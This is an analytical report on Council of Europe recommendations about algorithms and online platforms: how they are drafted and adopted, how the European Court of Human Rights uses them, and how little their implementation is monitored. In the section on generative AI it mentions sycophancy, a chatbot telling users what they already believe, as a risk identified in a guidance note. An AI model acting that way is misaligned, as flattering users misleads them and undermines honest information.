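# Council of Europe recommendations on algorithms and online platforms: implementation, effectiveness and criticism

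## What the recommendations ask of states and companies

The Council of Europe, based in Strasbourg, is an organisation of 46 states that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is separate from the European Union (EU), though all 27 EU states are members. The United Kingdom, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine also belong, and Digital Policy Alert's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)4 on online safety* (2026) lists the full membership. Unlike the EU, the Council of Europe cannot pass laws that bind its members or the companies that trade in them. Its binding instruments are treaties, which each state chooses whether to join. The most important is the European Convention on Human Rights ("the Convention"). The European Court of Human Rights ("the Court") rules on breaches of the Convention, and states must comply with its judgments. The organisation also produces a large body of soft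 law, meaning written standards that states agree on without a legal duty to follow them. Since 2018 it has added four recommendations and a declaration that deal mainly with algorithms and online platforms.

### How a text comes to be adopted

The Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body, in which every member government has a seat, issues recommendations and declarations. The Steering Committee on Media and Information Society (CDMSI), made up of government representatives, does the preparatory work on media and internet questions. The CDMSI's terms of reference, set by the Committee of Ministers, list its tasks, deadlines and budget. Civil society groups, businesses and academics can attend CDMSI meetings as observers but cannot vote, according to the Council of Europe's *Steering Committee on Media and Information Society (CDMSI) and expert committees*.

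The CDMSI usually leaves the first draft to a smaller committee of experts. For the most recent recommendation, on online safety, the experts finished their draft in the autumn of 2025, and the CDMSI reviewed it section by section that December. This stage can be political. According to the minutes (Council of Europe, *28th Plenary meeting*, 2026), a representative of the European Commission said that the EU's governments had endorsed a common position on the draft, binding on them under EU law, and put forward further amendments. The CDMSI made a number of changes, approved the draft and sent it to the Committee of Ministers, which adopted it on 8 April 2026 (Council of Europe, *Meeting of the Ministers’ Deputies on 8 April 2026*, 2026).

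A draft recommendation can be weakened after the experts finish it and before ministers adopt it. When the experts had completed their work on the 2020 text on algorithms, the digital rights organisation Access Now pointed out in *Algorithmic accountability* that the result now depended on government representatives, who could propose changes and new wording. It urged them to adopt the strongest version they could.

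The legal basis for a recommendation is Article 15.b of the organisation's Statute. The organisation's legal adviser, Polakiewicz, explains in *Roundtable on Regulation in the 21st Century* that this article allows the Committee of Ministers to put its conclusions in the form of recommendations to governments and to ask them what they have done in response. Article 20 of the Statute still requires a unanimous vote, but in November 1994 the ministers' deputies, who do most of the Committee's work, made a gentleman's agreement that no delegation would insist on unanimity once two-thirds of the votes were in favour. If all 46 states vote, that means 31 votes. The EU's 27 members would then need four votes from outside the Union to pass a recommendation, but they can block one if they all vote against it.

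A government that objects to part of a recommendation can allow its adoption and record a "reservation". Polakiewicz concedes that this treaty-law term does not strictly apply to a non-binding text. He sees the practice as a sign that states treat recommendations as real norms, since they would have no reason to opt out of a text that meant nothing. That is a fair inference about the states that enter reservations, though he adds that the practice has remained limited. For other states, a vote in favour is weak evidence that they plan to change the law.

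### Intermediaries and manipulation: 2018 and 2019

The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2018)2* covers internet intermediaries, which are companies such as social networks and search engines that connect users or host, rank or index other people's content. Much of it protects these companies, and through them their users, from governments. An authority that wants content taken down should first obtain an order from a court, or from an independent administrative body whose decisions a court can review. There are exceptions for material that is illegal in any context, such as child sexual abuse images, and for urgent cases that meet the conditions of the European Convention on Human Rights. States should not impose a general duty on intermediaries to monitor what they carry or store, whether with people or software.

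A platform may become liable for an illegal post if it learns of the post, typically through a complaint or "notice", and fails to act quickly. The ministers accept this arrangement, but a company that risks a penalty for leaving up an illegal post and none for deleting a legal one has an incentive to delete when in doubt, especially if it must decide within hours. Under the guideline on notices, states should therefore design notice procedures that do not reward the removal of legal content, for example by avoiding unduly short deadlines.

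Companies should regularly publish machine-readable transparency reports. These should cover all content restrictions and all requests for them, whether based on a court order, a private complaint or the company's own rules. States should also publish figures on their own requests.

Most of these guidelines use the word "should". A few use "shall", including the rule that any official demand to restrict content must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. The "shall" guidelines largely restate Article 10 of the Convention, which protects freedom of expression and already binds every member state. This makes the recommendation's influence harder to measure, because a government that follows one of these guidelines may only be doing what the Convention requires.

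A declaration is a looser instrument than a recommendation. Polakiewicz describes declarations as political statements that take stock of a problem, whereas recommendations set out principles for governments to implement. The Council of Europe's *Declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes* (2019) fits that description. The ministers warn that machine learning can now influence emotions and thoughts as well as predict choices, sometimes without people being aware of it, and that this threatens people's right to form opinions independently of automated systems. They encourage governments to open public debates on where permissible persuasion ends and unacceptable manipulation begins, and to put effective legal guarantees against manipulation in place. They do not define that boundary themselves, though they suggest that exploiting a person's vulnerabilities or cognitive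 biases may be unacceptable. They are more specific about elections, saying that voters should have access to comparable information across the political spectrum and should know about "political redlining", the practice of campaigning only to those most likely to be swayed.

### Algorithmic systems: 2020

The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1* (2020) applies well beyond platforms. It defines an algorithmic system as software that sorts, classifies, infers, recommends or decides, often by mathematical optimisation. This definition covers spam filters, recruitment tools and the systems police forces use to predict crime. Under the recommendation, governments should begin by reviewing their laws, policies, and own purchasing and use of such systems against the guidelines.

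The main tool is the human rights impact assessment, a study of how a system might harm people's rights and how to prevent that harm. Public bodies and their contractors should carry one out before buying a system, during development, and regularly while it is in use. For high-risk systems, roughly those that can have serious consequences for individuals or that people cannot avoid, states should make the assessment mandatory and have independent experts review it. Under the guidelines, no public authority should use a system if an assessment finds a significant risk that nobody can mitigate, and an authority already using it should stop at least until it has dealt with the risk.

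This rests on a precautionary principle. States should "require the refusal of certain systems" where deployment carries a high risk of irreversible damage, or where a system is so opaque that human control becomes impractical. This is among the strongest language in any of the texts, but also among the least specific. The ministers name no system that meets either condition, so governments reading the sentence in good faith could ban quite different systems or none.

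### Expression and online safety: 2022 and 2026

The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2022)13* (2022) again deals with speech. It says states should restrict the spread of content only if it is illegal. For content that is legal but may harm other people's rights, states should look for safeguards instead, bearing in mind that platforms have milder tools than deletion, such as labels or lower ranking. Regulation should focus mainly on how companies rank, moderate and remove content, and less on the content itself.

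The same recommendation has a long section on research, because companies hold most of the data needed to study their effects. States should secure access to this data for independent researchers. Researchers who want data on individual users should be vetted by an independent scientific institution, belong to a university and have ethical approval. Accredited research organisations might also be given a route to access. The companies should have no say over the design, analysis or publication of the research.

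The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)4* (2026) gives the most detail on what governments should require of platforms. It places the heaviest duties on "platforms of significant influence", those whose size, reach or impact gives them a substantial role in shaping public information. States should require these companies to assess how their design and operation affect human rights and democracy, to publish documentation of the assessments, and to take the necessary protective measures before changing their design. Users should be able to opt out of particular types of recommendation, hide types of content and block other users. Users significantly affected by a moderation decision should be able to appeal to an independent body outside the company.

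The 2026 recommendation repeats and tightens older guidelines. Its ban on general monitoring is almost word for word that of 2018. On removals, the ministers add that a notice should not have the legal force of an order just because a public authority sent it, which closes a loophole in the 2018 guideline. They also widen what states may restrict. The 2022 recommendation distinguished only between legal and illegal content, but the 2026 recommendation also recognises content that is "legal but regulated", such as material with an age limit or opinion polls shortly before a vote. For material that the law withholds from children, states should require effective age checks that respect privacy and do not disproportionately exclude children from online life.

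In 2018 the ministers focused heavily on what governments should not do to intermediaries. By 2026 they had kept those limits but devoted far more space to what governments should demand of platforms.

### The guidelines on generative AI

The Committee of Ministers had also set up an expert committee to help the CDMSI produce guidance on generative AI and freedom of expression by the end of 2025. The CDMSI adopted the *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) at its plenary of 3–5 December 2025. The note is not a recommendation, and the Committee of Ministers did not adopt it. The deputies "took note" of it on 8 April 2026, at the meeting where they adopted the online safety recommendation.

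The expert committee's task had been to write a guidance note from the start, so this was not a demotion. The Council of Europe's *Public consultation on the draft guidance note* had already described the text as "non-binding guidance". Still, the note carries only the CDMSI's authority.

The note examines generative AI at three layers: the base model, the tool that developers build from it, and the product that people use. One risk at the tool layer is sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to tell users what they already believe. The CDMSI advises states to set up independent observatories with permanent facilities for testing these systems, and to include freedom of expression in human rights impact assessments. Possible remedies include allowing regulators to suspend a product until its provider corrects it. According to the minutes of the December plenary, members amended the draft partly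 to avoid "overly prescriptive language" and to allow for differing national approaches.

### Who has to act, and who has to report

All four recommendations address governments. The 2018 and 2020 texts each contain a part on what companies should do, but the heading in the 2018 recommendation describes these as responsibilities "that States should aim to ensure". They bind a platform only where a national parliament or the EU has written them into law. The ministers also seek voluntary compliance, relying on the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies have a responsibility to respect human rights whether or not their governments do. In the 2020 recommendation they ask companies to uphold several of the standards even where states have not regulated, but set no penalty for companies that decline.

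Governments are under somewhat more pressure, depending on the wording of the review clause. The 2018 recommendation asks states to "review regularly the measures taken to implement this Recommendation", but not to report the results. The 2020 recommendation also asks them to "report domestically and within the Committee of Ministers", and so to account to other governments. The 2022 recommendation repeats this clause. Neither wording sets a date. The first deadline came in 2026, when the Council of Europe's *Online safety and empowerment of users and content creators* (2026) asked that the ministers be informed within four years, by April 2030, of measures taken, progress and remaining shortcomings. The 2019 declaration has no review clause, but Article 15.b allows the Committee of Ministers to request information on any of the recommendations regardless of what their clauses say.

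It remains disputed whether such texts change conduct. *The Council of Europe Shows What Good Platform Regulation Looks Like* (2026), written for Tech Policy Press by a contributor to the drafting of the 2026 recommendation, calls the recommendation "a worthy model" for new regulation. Legislators need not follow it, and the CDMSI's members seem aware of this. At the Council of Europe's *29th Plenary meeting* (2026), in June, they stressed the need for effective follow-up, notably through national implementation measures. Evidence of influence is easy to overstate. A court or ministry may cite a recommendation without acting differently because of it. A statute may resemble a recommendation because its drafters worked from the text, because both follow the Court's judgments, or because EU law required the same thing. Showing that a recommendation changed what a government or platform did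 requires some reason to think it would otherwise have acted differently.

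## The case that non-binding recommendations still shape law

Supporters of the recommendations argue that a text without legal force can still enter the law, either because states write it into a treaty or because the Court relies on it when deciding what the Convention requires.

### Speed, reach and reservations

Polakiewicz, the Council of Europe's legal adviser, points out that a treaty binds only the states that ratify it, often after a long domestic procedure. A recommendation applies to every member state as soon as the ministers adopt it, and they can amend it by adopting another. They have revised the European Prison Rules, a recommendation, several times, most recently in 2020. Polakiewicz adds that the Council of Europe now includes almost every European state, which makes it harder to find enough support for a treaty. Governments agree more easily on principles that each can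 put into practice in its own way. This suits new technology, where they may want a common policy before they know which rules work.

These are good reasons to write recommendations, but they do not show that anyone follows them. A government may agree quickly to a text because it can ignore it with few consequences. Polakiewicz cites the reservations that some governments record as evidence that governments take the texts seriously. States enter reservations mainly where a principle conflicts with their policy or would require substantial changes to domestic law, so at least some governments check a recommendation against their own law when they adopt it.

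Polakiewicz's most detailed example is Recommendation No. R(87) 15, a 1987 text on how the police use personal data. Ireland entered reservations to it, then withdrew some in 1998 because it had passed new laws on data protection and freedom of information and had joined the Europol Convention, a binding treaty on police cooperation. Polakiewicz does not say whether the recommendation influenced those laws.

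The same recommendation did acquire legal force elsewhere. The treaty that implements the Schengen Agreement, the basis of Europe's passport-free travel area, names the 1987 text and, in an article on the transfer of personal data, commits the parties to a level of protection that complies with its principles. The recommendation's influence is plain in this case, but such cases seem to be unusual. Polakiewicz speaks of "at least one instance", and the Committee of Ministers has adopted close to a thousand recommendations in over seventy years.

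### Recommendations as a first step towards treaties

More often, according to Polakiewicz, a recommendation plays a "piloting role" by helping governments reach a consensus that they later turn into a treaty. Recommendations preceded both the 1997 convention on biomedicine and the 2001 convention on cybercrime. In about 2021, he said something similar was happening with artificial intelligence.

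The Council of Europe adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in 2024, four years after the recommendation on algorithmic systems, but this sequence is weak evidence that the recommendation contributed to the treaty. The treaty was not drafted by the CDMSI, which had prepared the recommendation, but by another committee whose members could draw on many other sources, including the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU's work on its own AI law. Stronger evidence would be wording or concepts that the treaty shares with the recommendation and with no other likely source, or a negotiating record showing that delegates relied on the recommendation.

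But Polakiewicz also says a recent recommendation can delay a treaty, because governments can argue that they should first see how states implement it. This happened with public access to official documents, where a treaty came only in 2009 and did not enter into force until 2020. He saw no prospect of a treaty following the 2010 recommendation on discrimination against lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people.

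### How a recommendation enters a judgment

Recommendations can enter law by a second route, through the Court's judgments, as *In Between Ambition and Caution* (Demir and Nemec, 2026) describes. A judgment sets out the facts, then the relevant national and international legal materials, and then the Court's own assessment. A recommendation may appear only among the materials, but if the judges also rely on it in their assessment, it can help determine what a Convention right means. A state that loses the case must then comply with the judgment, even though the recommendation itself was not binding.

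Some citations take very little work. In *Magyar Jeti Zrt v. Hungary*, the European Court of Human Rights listed a 2007 recommendation on the internet under "relevant international law and practice" by reproducing a summary from a 2011 judgment against Ukraine.

Demir and Nemec find that when the Court relies on soft law, it does so for several purposes. It may use soft law to clarify a vague term or to show that European states agree on a standard. When it finds such agreement, it tends to narrow the "margin of appreciation", the room it leaves each state to decide for itself. Soft law can also help the Court work out a positive obligation, meaning something a state must do rather than refrain from doing. The Convention contains no explicit duty to prevent domestic abuse, but in *Opuz v. Türkiye* (2009) the Court used a Committee of Ministers recommendation and another from a United Nations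 committee to help spell out Türkiye's obligations on domestic violence.

The argument from agreement is limited because a recommendation can pass without unanimity and despite reservations. Its adoption shows only that most governments were willing to endorse a standard, not that their laws meet it.

Glas (2017), in *The European Court of Human Rights' Use of Non-Binding and Standard-Setting Council...*, examined how the Court uses Council of Europe documents in a sample of 795 judgments. She looked at how many judgments cite such a document, which body produced it, where in the judgment it appears and what purpose it seems to serve. She then asked how much it mattered to the reasoning, and why the Court did or did not follow it. Her study separates citation from use. The Court lists international materials in many judgments, but it uses them to decide whether a state violated the Convention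 in only some of those.

Staes (2018), in *When the European Court of Human Rights refers to External Instruments*, studied all 136 cases from November 2008 to the end of 2015 in the Grand Chamber, the Court's most authoritative formation. She counted references to external instruments only where the Court develops its legal argument. About 70 per cent of the cases contained at least one, with the yearly share ranging from 63 to 80 per cent. This includes references to binding treaties, foreign law and reports by non-governmental organisations, so the share that drew on a recommendation is presumably much lower. The Court also sometimes cited a text and then ignored or contradicted it.

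Staes found it "extremely rare" for the Court to expand the Convention openly on the basis of non-binding texts. She usually found subtler effects on a particular argument or legal criterion. These texts may therefore influence the Court in ways that are difficult to prove.

In *What Is Law for the European Court of Human Rights?*, Dzehtsiarou (2018) considers it legitimate for the Court to treat Council of Europe documents as persuasive authority, since the same organisation produced them and the Convention for similar ends. But he notes that finding a reference in a judgment is much easier than establishing what it contributed. In *O'Keeffe v. Ireland* (2014), for example, the Court held that Ireland had failed in its duty to protect children from sexual abuse at school. To establish that duty, it cited both recommendations of the Parliamentary Assembly, the Council of Europe's body of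 national parliamentarians, and a treaty, the European Social Charter, so an outside reader cannot tell whether the recommendations were needed.

### Delfi and Sanchez

In *Delfi v. Estonia* (2015), the Court quoted a recommendation on the media and then reasoned from it. Delfi ran a news portal, and the Estonian courts had held it liable for unlawful comments that readers posted under an article, even though it removed them once it received a complaint. Delfi argued that holding it liable violated its freedom of expression.

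*Is Delfi restricting freedom of expression online in Estonia?* reproduces the key passage of the Grand Chamber's judgment. The Court quoted the 2011 recommendation on a new notion of media, under which states should take a "differentiated and graduated approach". All media companies and intermediaries should have protection, but its form and level, and the responsibilities that come with it, should depend on what each does. In the next sentence, which begins with "Therefore", the Court concluded that, because of the particular nature of the internet, a news portal's duties may differ to some degree from those of a traditional publisher.

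The 2011 recommendation was clearly part of the argument, but the Court found no violation and let Delfi's liability stand. The recommendation supported the idea that a portal is not simply a newspaper, but it did not settle how much less responsibility a portal should bear. The judges could probably have drawn the same distinction from Article 10 of the Convention. The recommendation itself requires any limits on responsibility to conform to that article.

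The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights cited the 2018 recommendation on intermediaries in *Sanchez v. France* (2023). French courts had convicted a politician for failing to promptly delete hate speech that other people had posted on his public Facebook account. The Grand Chamber reproduced the recommendation's description of what intermediaries do. It also quoted a 2022 recommendation on hate speech, in which the ministers urge states to cooperate with intermediaries in line with the 2018 text.

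In *Sanchez*, the Court upheld the conviction but accepted that criminal liability for intermediaries can have a chilling effect on users (Voorhoof, 2023). The 2018 recommendation reflects a similar concern, as it aims to avoid penalties that encourage the removal of legal posts. This resemblance does not show which text influenced the other. The Council of Europe's ministers based the recommendation on states' obligations under the Convention "as interpreted by the European Court of Human Rights", so it would naturally agree with a later judgment that quotes it. They also wrote its guidelines mainly with companies in mind, so the guidelines are unlikely to have determined the outcome of a case about a politician's Facebook account. The citation in *Sanchez* is therefore poor evidence that the recommendation changed the result.

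The *Sanchez* judgment may also have made the Court a less useful channel for soft law on this subject. Husovec, Grote and colleagues (2024), in *Grand confusion after Sanchez v. France*, argue that it left the *Delfi* test "absolutely unpredictable". If they are right, governments will struggle to work out what the Court expects on intermediary liability, let alone which expectations came from a recommendation.

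### Whether the Court turns recommendations into duties

Judge Pinto de Albuquerque (2016) made a much bolder claim for soft law in *Case of Muršić v. Croatia*, arguing that a non-binding text can "harden" until it has the same legal effects as a treaty. He listed seven factors that contribute to this, including prescriptive language, precise content, detailed preparatory work, wide support among states, and some mechanism for following up on compliance. "Hardened soft law is on a par with binding international law", he wrote, and he argued that a state that flouts it acts unlawfully. By these criteria, there is a fair case that the 2026 recommendation on online safety is hardening, because it has detailed guidelines and a reporting deadline. The case is weaker for the sentence in the 2020 recommendation about refusing certain algorithmic systems, since the ministers did not say which systems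 they meant.

But Pinto de Albuquerque was partly dissenting in that case, which concerned overcrowding in a Croatian prison. He would have found a violation for the whole period in which the prisoner had less than four square metres of personal space, the minimum for shared cells mentioned in the official commentary to the European Prison Rules. The majority did not adopt that threshold and, according to him, assumed that the ministers' standards did not bind them. The Prison Rules are among the Council of Europe's most developed recommendations. If the Court can set part of them aside, it has little apparent reason to defer more to newer and vaguer texts on algorithms.

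Demir and Nemec argue more modestly that the Court uses soft law to specify duties already in the Convention, not to create new ones. This view fits the Court's practice better. An applicant who shows only that a state ignored a recommendation will lose, because the Court can find a violation only of the Convention or its protocols.

Demir and Nemec examine how the European Court of Human Rights used non-binding material in its climate judgments of April 2024. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*, the Court drew on a wide range of such material and held that the right to private and family life includes a right to effective state protection from the serious effects of climate change. In *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others*, young applicants invoked non-binding principles on cross-border harm to argue that states owed duties to people outside their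 territory. The Court refused to extend its jurisdiction on that basis. Demir and Nemec take the refusal as a sign that the Court does not use non-binding material to widen the Convention's scope.

The refusal shows that there is a limit, but the Swiss case shows how easily people can disagree about where it lies. The Swiss government objected that case law must not extend the scope of the Convention and, according to Demir and Nemec, declared that it would not implement the judgment. A duty that judges regard as implicit in an old right can look new to the government that has to carry it out. Whether the duty is implicit or new, the Court requires a state to do something that the words of the Convention did not spell out, so the dispute matters less to the question of whether soft law has influence than it does to the parties. It has more bearing on how long governments will tolerate the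 practice.

On 22 May 2025, nine governments (Austria, Belgium, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) published an open letter asking whether the Court had in some cases extended the Convention too far beyond the original intentions behind it. They also complained that the Court's interpretations had limited their ability to make political decisions. Demir and Nemec use the letter to introduce their defence of soft law, but the passages they quote about the Court do not mention soft law and give the expulsion of foreign criminals as their example. Dzehtsiarou quotes an earlier complaint by David Cameron, then the British prime minister, who said in 2012 that the Court was sometimes "too ready to substitute its judgment" for that of national authorities. The letter is evidence of resistance to broad interpretation in general, which may make judges more cautious with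 recommendations too.

As Demir and Nemec note, Glas records a related worry among critics that governments may agree to fewer or weaker texts if they expect the Court to turn them into obligations. If so, the influence that supporters value could lead to fewer recommendations worth citing.

### The "normative force" of the 2026 recommendation

Six days after the ministers adopted the 2026 recommendation, Owen Bennett, a former head of international online safety at the British regulator Ofcom, wrote in Tech Policy Press that such texts have no legal effect but make up for it in "normative force". He argues that states remain the world's main source of legitimacy, so an agreement among more than 40 of them matters, especially when it comes from an organisation devoted to human rights.

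Bennett also thinks the recommendation is safer to copy than existing laws. The EU's main law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act (DSA), and the UK's Online Safety Act both rely on protections for rights and the rule of law that lie outside the acts, so a government elsewhere could copy the powers without the protections. The recommendation includes those protections in its framework. This is a sensible reason for a country writing its first online safety law to prefer the recommendation, though a government that wanted only the powers would prefer to copy the existing laws.

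Bennett discloses that he had a part in the drafting, which he calls minor. He was writing six days after the recommendation was adopted, too early to observe any influence, and his argument is about why governments ought to follow it. Its influence will also be difficult to check later because, as he points out, it borrows much from European laws, including the DSA's heavier duties for the largest platforms. If a country adopts similar duties in a few years, its legislators may have taken them from the DSA.

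The provisions that go further than current law are a fairer test of the recommendation's influence. Bennett singles out the call for large platforms to support "middleware", outside software that can curate or moderate what a user sees, and the emphasis on collective redress, which allows users to pursue complaints together. If provisions like these begin to appear in national laws, and legislators name the recommendation as their source, the DSA will not explain their adoption.

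## The case that recommendations without monitoring change too little

A government can vote for a recommendation and then do nothing without breaking any law, and unless someone checks, other governments may not notice. The sceptical case draws on scholars who question how far such texts can influence private companies, and on the Council of Europe's own records, which show that checking what governments did afterwards has rarely been anyone's job.

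### Texts for governments, power with companies

*The Council of Europe and Internet Intermediaries: A Case Study of Tentative Posturing*, a chapter by the media law scholar McGonagle (2019), is less harsh than its subtitle. McGonagle calls the organisation's stance tentative mainly because rules for a new and complex medium are hard to design, and because a human rights system built around states and individuals has trouble reaching powerful companies. He finds the Court's case law more tentative than the ministers' recommendations, which he considers "politically persuasive" and able to deal with problems before they reach a court. He counts state reporting and monitoring as parts of the organisation's system for protecting expression, but does not argue that a lack of monitoring is what holds the platform texts back.

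He specifically objects that the 2018 recommendation on intermediaries never uses the term "hate speech" and mentions "hatred" only in passing, though it was an obvious place for guidance. Companies needed that guidance because no binding legal definition of hate speech exists. The Court added to the uncertainty in *Delfi* by dropping an element usually present in such cases, that the speech targets people as members of a group. Moderators who cannot tell which posts are illegal will tend to delete legal ones too. The ministers could address this criticism by writing another text, and in 2022 they issued a separate recommendation on hate speech.

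McGonagle also describes competing expectations. In 2016 leading technology companies adopted a code of conduct, driven by the European Commission, that focuses on removing illegal hate speech very quickly, with little emphasis on safeguards for expression. Two years later the Council of Europe's ministers advised states against unduly short removal deadlines. A company that has promised the Commission to act quickly has little reason to slow down because of the Council's advice to governments.

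Other contributors to *Human Rights in the Age of Platforms* explain why advice to governments may have no further effect. According to Callamard, the prevailing legal view is that companies have no human rights obligations in the strict sense, and that states have a duty to regulate them. Jørgensen (2019), the book's editor, observes that the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights depend on states being willing to turn them into regulation and on companies being willing to comply. The recommendations rely on those principles when they address companies, so they have the same weakness. The Court cannot easily make up for missing oversight either because, as McGonagle notes, a state ordinarily has no duty to step in when a platform's interference is minor and the user can still speak effectively elsewhere.

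Meryem Marzouki took part in several of the Council of Europe's expert committees between 2005 and 2013, and her study of its texts combines what she saw there with interviews, archival research and document analysis. In *A Decade of CoE Digital Constitutionalism Efforts* (2019), she counts 34 soft-law texts on the online environment, all from about ten years of the organisation's work on media and internet governance. The media and internet division had no treaties to oversee, unlike colleagues working on data protection and cybercrime, and Marzouki suggests that it compensated for the non-binding nature of its texts with their number, variety and breadth. In an earlier outline of the study, *The Fabric of International Digital Soft Law at the Council of Europe*, she adds that the division also compensated through its unusual openness to participants other than governments.

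Marzouki attributes this activity to changes inside international organisations and to a wider shift in thinking about rights online, away from state enforcement and towards a prominent role for private actors. She studies how the texts came about, so her work is not evidence that governments ignored them. But 34 texts in ten years is roughly one every three and a half months, and probably few ministries reviewed national law against each of them. A division that compensates for weak instruments by producing more of them also has less time to check whether governments acted on the earlier ones.

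### Who controls the wording

Governments may also weaken a recommendation before they adopt it. This was the concern behind Access Now's *Experts are finished, politicians to deliver* (2019). In August of that year, Access Now and the Wikimedia Foundation had asked for mandatory human rights impact assessments wherever public authorities deploy algorithmic systems, with a meaningful review by an independent oversight body. In November, Access Now welcomed the experts' finished draft on these systems "with great enthusiasm".

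In the recommendation they adopted in 2020, ministers call for mandatory assessments with independent review only for high-risk systems, which is narrower than Access Now had requested. The experts may have chosen that limit themselves, and only a comparison of successive drafts would show whether government delegates introduced it.

The contrast between independent experts and political delegates is also less sharp than the warning implies. Under its terms of reference, the expert committee that drafted the 2026 recommendation on online safety had seven government representatives and six independent experts appointed by the Secretary General. Governments therefore had a majority before the draft reached the CDMSI, and the minutes do not describe the changes the CDMSI then made.

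None of this is improper, since governments are unlikely to implement a text they had no part in writing. But the same governments negotiate the wording, adopt it and decide what to do at home, and their representatives on the CDMSI then have to follow up.

### What the CDMSI has to check

The ministers have instructed the CDMSI to "follow the implementation of the non-binding instruments that it has prepared" in each version of its terms of reference since 2022. They use a stronger verb for one text, the 2016 recommendation on the safety of journalists, whose implementation the CDMSI must "oversee".

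The CDMSI's deliverables, the documents and activities it must complete by a set date, give a better idea of what following implementation involves. The Council of Europe's *Steering Committee on Media and Information Society (CDMSI)* (2021) lists those for 2022–2025. Its *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee on Media and Information Society* contains the next list, which the ministers revised in a document of the same title (2025).

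| Terms of reference | Deliverables | Hate speech recommendation | Defamation standards | 2018 and 2020 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2025 | 15 | Review due end of 2025 | New guidelines | No review listed |
| 2024–2027 | 14 | Review due end of 2027 | New guidelines | No review listed |
| 2024–2027, revised for 2026–2027 | 13 | Review due end of 2027 | Review due end of 2027 | No review listed |

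The hate speech review was delayed by two years. In the original 2024–2027 list, officials classed eight of the 14 deliverables as new proposals and only the hate speech review as a review of implementation. The revised list replaces new guidelines with a review of defamation standards, which is a modest move towards checking. But both reviews have priority level 2, while a new recommendation on media pluralism and a new guidance note on media regulators have level 1.

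The ministers did not set the CDMSI a deadline for reviewing the 2018 and 2020 recommendations in any of the three lists. The closest item, in the 2022–2025 list, was guidance on transparency in content moderation, which the 2018 recommendation covers. That item called for further advice, not a review, and it does not appear in the later lists. The recommendations may still have been examined in other ways, since a government could report directly to the Committee of Ministers, as the 2020 text requests, and delegates can raise either text at a meeting.

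The CDMSI invites states to report at its meetings on how they are applying existing standards. The Council of Europe's *Meeting report* (2026) for December 2025 summarises updates from three of the 46 states. Luxembourg described a draft media law and the launch of digital radio, Moldova new penalties for obstructing journalists, and Ukraine its media reforms and its efforts against disinformation. The Council of Europe's *Meeting report* (2026) for June 2026 summarises updates from Ukraine and Greece. Greece said that its planned media literacy strategy would draw on the CDMSI's recent guidance on disinformation, so governments do sometimes cite these documents. None of the summaries mentions the 2018 or 2020 recommendation. Governments that volunteer an update are also likely to have something good to report, and it is hard to know what to conclude about the forty or so that gave none.

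Much of what the CDMSI calls follow-up is publicity. In June 2026 the secretariat's account of recent follow-up consisted largely of launches, presentations and conferences. Members asked for more translation and dissemination, as well as for measures at national level. Officials need to be able to read a recommendation before they can apply it, but translating it does not show whether anyone has applied it.

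The reviews now under way go further. For hate speech, a consultant is drawing on examples of good national practice, a self-assessment tool, desk research, the Court's case law and reports by the European Commission against Racism and Intolerance, a Council of Europe monitoring body. The CDMSI also planned to ask delegates for their own accounts at its December 2026 meeting. For defamation, the secretariat sent governments a questionnaire, with answers due by 8 July 2026, and expected to finish the report by spring 2027. Governments supply much of the evidence for both reviews, but the monitoring body's reports do not depend on what governments choose to disclose. A reviewer of the 2020 recommendation on algorithms would probably have to gather more of that evidence from scratch.

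### Six days a year

The CDMSI is not equipped to monitor the implementation of every text. It holds two three-day plenary meetings a year, and its seven-member bureau meets twice a year for two days each time. For 2026 and 2027 the ministers set aside €142,300 a year for these meetings, to cover travel, interpretation, translation and printing. This annual budget is about €3,100 per member state and is almost the same in cash terms as the 2022 figure of €143,100. The secretariat has three posts for the committee.

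The meeting budget excludes salaries and the expert committees, which are funded separately. The committee now drafting the recommendation on media pluralism receives €41,400 a year for its meetings. Even if the plenary spent all six of its meeting days on national implementation, it would have less than an hour a year for each of the 46 countries. That is too little to examine each legal system against four long recommendations, and the plenary also has new texts to negotiate.

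The ministers have told the CDMSI to "follow the implementation" of everything it has prepared, which is unrealistic without more staff or a much shorter list of texts. The CDMSI could review selected texts, however. The hate speech and defamation projects show that it can hire a consultant or send out a questionnaire when the ministers require a review.

### Two recommendations from 2016

The recommendation on journalists' safety has received far more attention. The CDMSI has an implementation guide to promote, and in October 2023 the Council of Europe launched a five-year campaign called "Journalists Matter". Governments appoint national focal points, who connect the organisation with police, journalists and others in their countries. The organisation's ordinary budget funds most of the campaign, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta and the Netherlands have made voluntary contributions.

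This structure makes it possible to see which governments have taken at least the first step. The Council of Europe's *25th meeting of the Steering Committee on Media and Information Society* (2024) records that 38 states had appointed focal points by June 2024 and eight had not: Andorra, Belgium, Iceland, Liechtenstein, North Macedonia, Poland, San Marino and Türkiye. By December 2024, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged report* (2024), there were 39 focal points and 23 national committees or dialogue forums, and eight countries were implementing action plans.

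Far fewer governments took the steps that required more commitment. Almost every government could name a contact person, half had a committee or forum, and about one in six was carrying out a plan more than eight years after the recommendation. Even those plans may be partly due to other organisations, because the EU had also asked its members for national structures, and some countries had set them up while working with the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, a separate body. Delegates said the campaign's top-down approach and the reported reluctance of some journalists needed more thought.

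An independent expert, Peter Noorlander, also carried out a mid-term evaluation of the campaign, using desk research, 17 anonymous interviews and 34 survey responses. An evaluation of that size would be affordable for the texts on algorithms, and it would produce better evidence than voluntary updates in a plenary meeting.

Yet the example of journalists' safety also shows that monitoring can expose failures without persuading enough governments to act. The Council of Europe runs a platform where press freedom organisations publish alerts about threats to journalists and governments can respond. William Horsley of the Centre for Freedom of the Media, one of those organisations, told the CDMSI in June 2024 that the response from national authorities remained unsatisfactory.

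The ministers took a less demanding approach in their other 2016 recommendation, on internet freedom, which gave states a list of indicators and left them to assess themselves. This requires little work from the Council of Europe, but a government can delay the assessment, keep it private or rate itself generously. The indicators may be more useful to a campaign group or a national human rights institution, which can apply the same list and publish a more critical assessment.

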